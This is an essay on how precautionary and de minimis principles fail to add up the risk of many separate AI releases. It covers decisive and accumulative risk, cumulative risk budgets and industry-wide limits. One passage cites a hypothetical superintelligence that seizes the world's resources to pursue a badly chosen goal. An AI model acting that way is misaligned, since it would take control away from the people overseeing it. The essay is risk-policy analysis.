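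The philosopher Johanna Thoma set out this problem in "Time for Caution", and Kate Vredenburgh applies it to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The argument from ruin uses the same arithmetic to show that repeated risks are dangerous, whereas Thoma's problem is that a precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge one release, a year's releases or the whole development of AI. Vredenburgh thinks the principle will probably favour going ahead if we judge a single release, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are significant, but will probably recommend caution if we judge all the releases together. No choice is right on both views, since they recommend opposite things.

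Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, points out that a regulator might likewise have to allow each chemical in a set but ban the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't make one another more dangerous. To apply the principle safely, the regulator would have to remember every past decision and foresee every future one. Stefánsson's earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), proves that the difficulty arises even if people have no numbers and can only judge which outcomes are more likely than others.

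A company that weighs expected costs and benefits has less trouble, because that method has no cut-off. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a 0.1% chance of it costs $100 million on average. A release that carries this risk is worth it if it brings $150 million in benefits. So are 100 such releases, which bring $15 billion against an expected loss of at most $10 billion. But this works only if the company counts the $100 million every time, because rounding a small risk down to zero introduces a cut-off.

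### Which releases to count

The obvious fix is to keep a running total of the risk. After ten releases the total is just under 1%, and the eleventh would take it to about 1.1%, so the company has to act then. Its managers may object that the first ten releases did no harm and the risk from them has passed. Looking ahead from that point, they face a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from the next release, just as they did with the first.

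They are right about some risks. If a model could cause a disaster only in its first month on sale, the risk ends with that month. But if the company published the model's weights, people can still misuse them years later, so that risk still belongs in the total.

The managers could instead consider the combined risk of all the releases they plan to make. With 100 planned, they would see the 9.5% risk. But a company that plans only ten releases at a time will find a risk just below 1% in every plan and never have to act. Vredenburgh expects cultural and other factors to determine how far ahead decision-makers look. She doubts that politicians will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

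### Why no single step seems to cross the line

A running total is easier to enforce if the limit is a precise number, such as 1%, but many precautionary rules use vague words such as "significant". Everyone at the company might agree that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is not significant and that 9.5% is. But each release adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, and it is hard to believe that such a small increase could make an insignificant risk significant, so there is always an argument for one more release. Vredenburgh notes that this can happen even when people know they are close to the threshold.

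Stefánsson's 2018 paper shows that a rule can be inconsistent for a similar reason. Suppose a rule ignores very small increases in risk when the benefit is large enough. The rule may then rank one release above none, two above one, and so on up to 100. But the difference in risk between none and 100 is not small, so the rule also ranks none above 100.

A sharp limit stops the slide, but it can make a trivial difference matter enormously. In Stefánsson's example, a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic is about to decide against a lockdown. Its advisers agree that the number of extra patients in intensive care would stay at least one below the number the government regards as catastrophic. Then the least trusted expert predicts one more patient, enough to reach that number. If preventing catastrophe has absolute priority, no economic gain can now justify staying open.

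Most of the problem in that example comes from absolute priority. A company can accept a somewhat arbitrary limit, as drivers do. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly worse than driving at 30, yet a speed limit works better than an instruction not to drive too fast. Whether the company chooses 0.9% or 1.1% matters little, as long as it chooses in advance and doesn't change the limit to allow a tempting release.

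### Decisive and accumulative risk

Any one of the 100 releases could cause the catastrophe by itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive. Her standard example is a superintelligence that suddenly takes over the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

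She imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and criminals can break into networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust obstructs the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

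A catastrophe could result from many separate decisions to use AI, none of which looks like a decision about human survival. The danger of each new use depends on how much AI is already in place, so an accurate assessment of that use alone can still miss the risk the uses create together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a huge cyberattack, and a country would recover from it unless at least 60 of its 100 electricity companies relied on the same AI model. The first 59 companies to adopt the model would leave the chance of collapse at zero, and the sixtieth would raise it to 5%.

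In practice nobody knows where the tipping point is. If it is equally likely to be at any number from 1 to 100, each adoption adds 0.05% on average, and an assessor should report that figure. Similarly, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Thresholds in Ethics* describes a project that set out to show that many individual actions do cause a threshold to be crossed, contrary to the common assumption that one person's action makes no difference. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* deals with a harder case, in which there is no sharp tipping point and perhaps no fact about whether one more contribution played any part. It would still be odd to conclude that the contributions are harmless, since without them there would be no harm.

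Accidents are a poor warning of accumulative risk. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over several decades. Until reserves fell below a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so failures didn't lead to stricter regulation.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be permanent. But the scope problem doesn't depend on her scenario. Vredenburgh observes that decisive risks can build up too, if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction.

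### Ten careful developers

If ten developers each make 10 of the 100 releases, each finds a total risk just under 1%, even after counting all its own releases. None of them has to act, but the industry's total is still 9.5%.

Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. *Against the De Minimis Principle*, by Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, describes what happens if the cut-off depends on how many people are exposed. If a hazard gives each of 60 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a national government expects 60 deaths and may well consider that too many. If 100 districts of 600,000 people decide separately, each expects 0.6 deaths and may ignore the hazard, although the expected national total is still 60.

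In a later paper, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren answer two critics, Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". The principle is surely useful to an official who can't investigate every risk, but somebody else then has to add up the risks that all the officials ignore.

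### What one developer should do alone

A developer's own safeguards matter even when its release adds only a small share of the total risk. If a safeguard halves the 0.1% risk of one release, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, it saves $50 million on average. One of the other 99 releases might cause the catastrophe anyway, which reduces the saving to about $45 million. A $5 million safeguard is still well worth buying, whatever the other developers do.

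The case for stopping alone is weaker. If one of the ten developers made no releases, the industry's total risk would fall from 9.5% to 8.6%, a reduction worth about $900 million under the same assumptions. That may be less than the benefits its ten models would have brought. If competitors made ten extra releases to win its customers, the total risk would not fall.

A developer's responsibility may go beyond comparing costs and benefits in this way. *Ethics of Precaution* argues that collective safety may require individuals to avoid risks that it would be in their own interest to take. One way to apply this to AI is to hold each developer to the standard that would keep the total risk under 1% if all developers met it. Each release would then need to be ten times safer, with a risk of 0.01%. A developer could do its part by meeting that standard without waiting for the others, but if it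 acted alone, the industry's total risk would fall only to 8.7%.

### Sharing out a limit on total risk

A limit on total risk deals with the scope problem directly, because every decision uses up part of the same allowance. If the limit is 1% and the company will make 100 releases, each may carry a 0.01% risk. The company has to know the number of releases in advance. If it guesses 100 and makes 200 at that level of risk, it exceeds the limit.

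A developer could avoid guessing how many releases there will be by letting each one use no more than a tenth of the remaining risk allowance. The first could use 0.1%, the second 0.09% and the third 0.081%, and the total would never exceed 1%, however many followed. But the fiftieth release would need a risk below about 1 in 175,000, and it is hard to imagine a test that could demonstrate this for a model more capable than any before it.

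The company must also know how the risks are related. If the only danger is a flaw that all 100 models share, and it would cause a catastrophe at the first release or never, the total risk is 0.1%, not 9.5%. If each model's figure allows for the AI already in use, the total can be at most the sum of the figures, 10%, so a company that adds them errs on the side of caution.

### Reviews, policies and industry-wide rules

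Regular reviews are easier to organise, but a company that reviews its ten releases each year without considering earlier years makes the same mistake as one that plans only ten releases at a time. Reviewers need the record of earlier years and, for accumulative risk, a way to measure how fragile society has become. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh recommends similar tests for AI but says that people still have to develop the methods. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data, alongside central control of the most advanced systems. She does not explain how these bodies would recognise a critical threshold before society crossed it.

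Limits on what a company may do between reviews also matter. Martimort and Guillouet, in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, model a technology that becomes more dangerous once its use passes a tipping point. They treat precaution as a cap on use that nobody can change for a fixed period. The cap has no value if everyone would know immediately that they had passed the tipping point. If they could pass it without noticing, decision-makers won't keep to the plan that was best at the start, and a cap can help hold them to it. In their model, the cap is most valuable when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because decision-makers would otherwise expand use too quickly. This is a reason not to let a company renegotiate its limit at every release, although a fixed cap also prevents it from responding to good news.

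A company could also judge its release policy as a whole instead of each release. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) suggests this approach for people who ignore very small probabilities. Someone who keeps refusing a tiny chance of a gigantic benefit will almost certainly miss out if the offers never end, so Pruss would apply the discounting to the policy of refusing rather than to each refusal. Similarly, a company would evaluate the policy "release every model with a risk of 0.1% or less" and find that it allows a risk of up to 9.5% over 100 releases. It would need to predict how often the policy will apply. It would also still have to choose a scope, but it would have to state openly whether the policy covers this year, the life of the company or the whole industry. The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies apply to one model at a time, so every model could comply without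 anyone calculating their combined risk.

Only an industry-wide rule covers the ten careful developers. Whoever runs it has to know about every company's releases, have risk estimates they can trust, and be able to stop a company that exceeds its share. If each company had a quota of risk, each would have an incentive to underestimate its own risks, so someone else would have to make the estimates. Companies might accept such a rule only after a serious accident. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change the law without being the catastrophe that the rule is meant to prevent.

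### Limits without probabilities

All these calculations used a figure of 0.1%, but nobody can supply such a figure for an unquantifiable risk. If informed estimates for one release run from 0.001% to 1%, the total for 100 independent releases is between 0.1% and 63%. A company then cannot tell whether it has reached a limit of 1%. Burri (2022) argues more generally that rules about imposing risks on others should not refer to quantified individual risks, because the available estimates rarely fit the situation of the person deciding.

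Comparing risks is easier than estimating them, but nobody can add comparisons up. People may agree that each release is less likely to cause a catastrophe than some familiar danger, and still not know whether 100 releases together are also less likely to cause one. They would have to compare the whole series with that danger.

A percentage limit can still work if safeguards bring even the highest credible risk estimate down to 0.01% per release. The total risk for 100 releases then stays below 1%, though people still have to agree on which estimates are credible.

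Otherwise a regulator can limit something it can count. In the electricity example, it could let no more than 30 of the 100 companies rely on the same model, without knowing the chance of an attack or where the tipping point is. That limit would prevent this kind of collapse if the tipping point were 60 companies, but not if it were 20. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100, and the chance of an attack is 5%, the limit cuts the chance of collapse from 5% to 1.5%. The other 70 companies would have to use different models or none at all.
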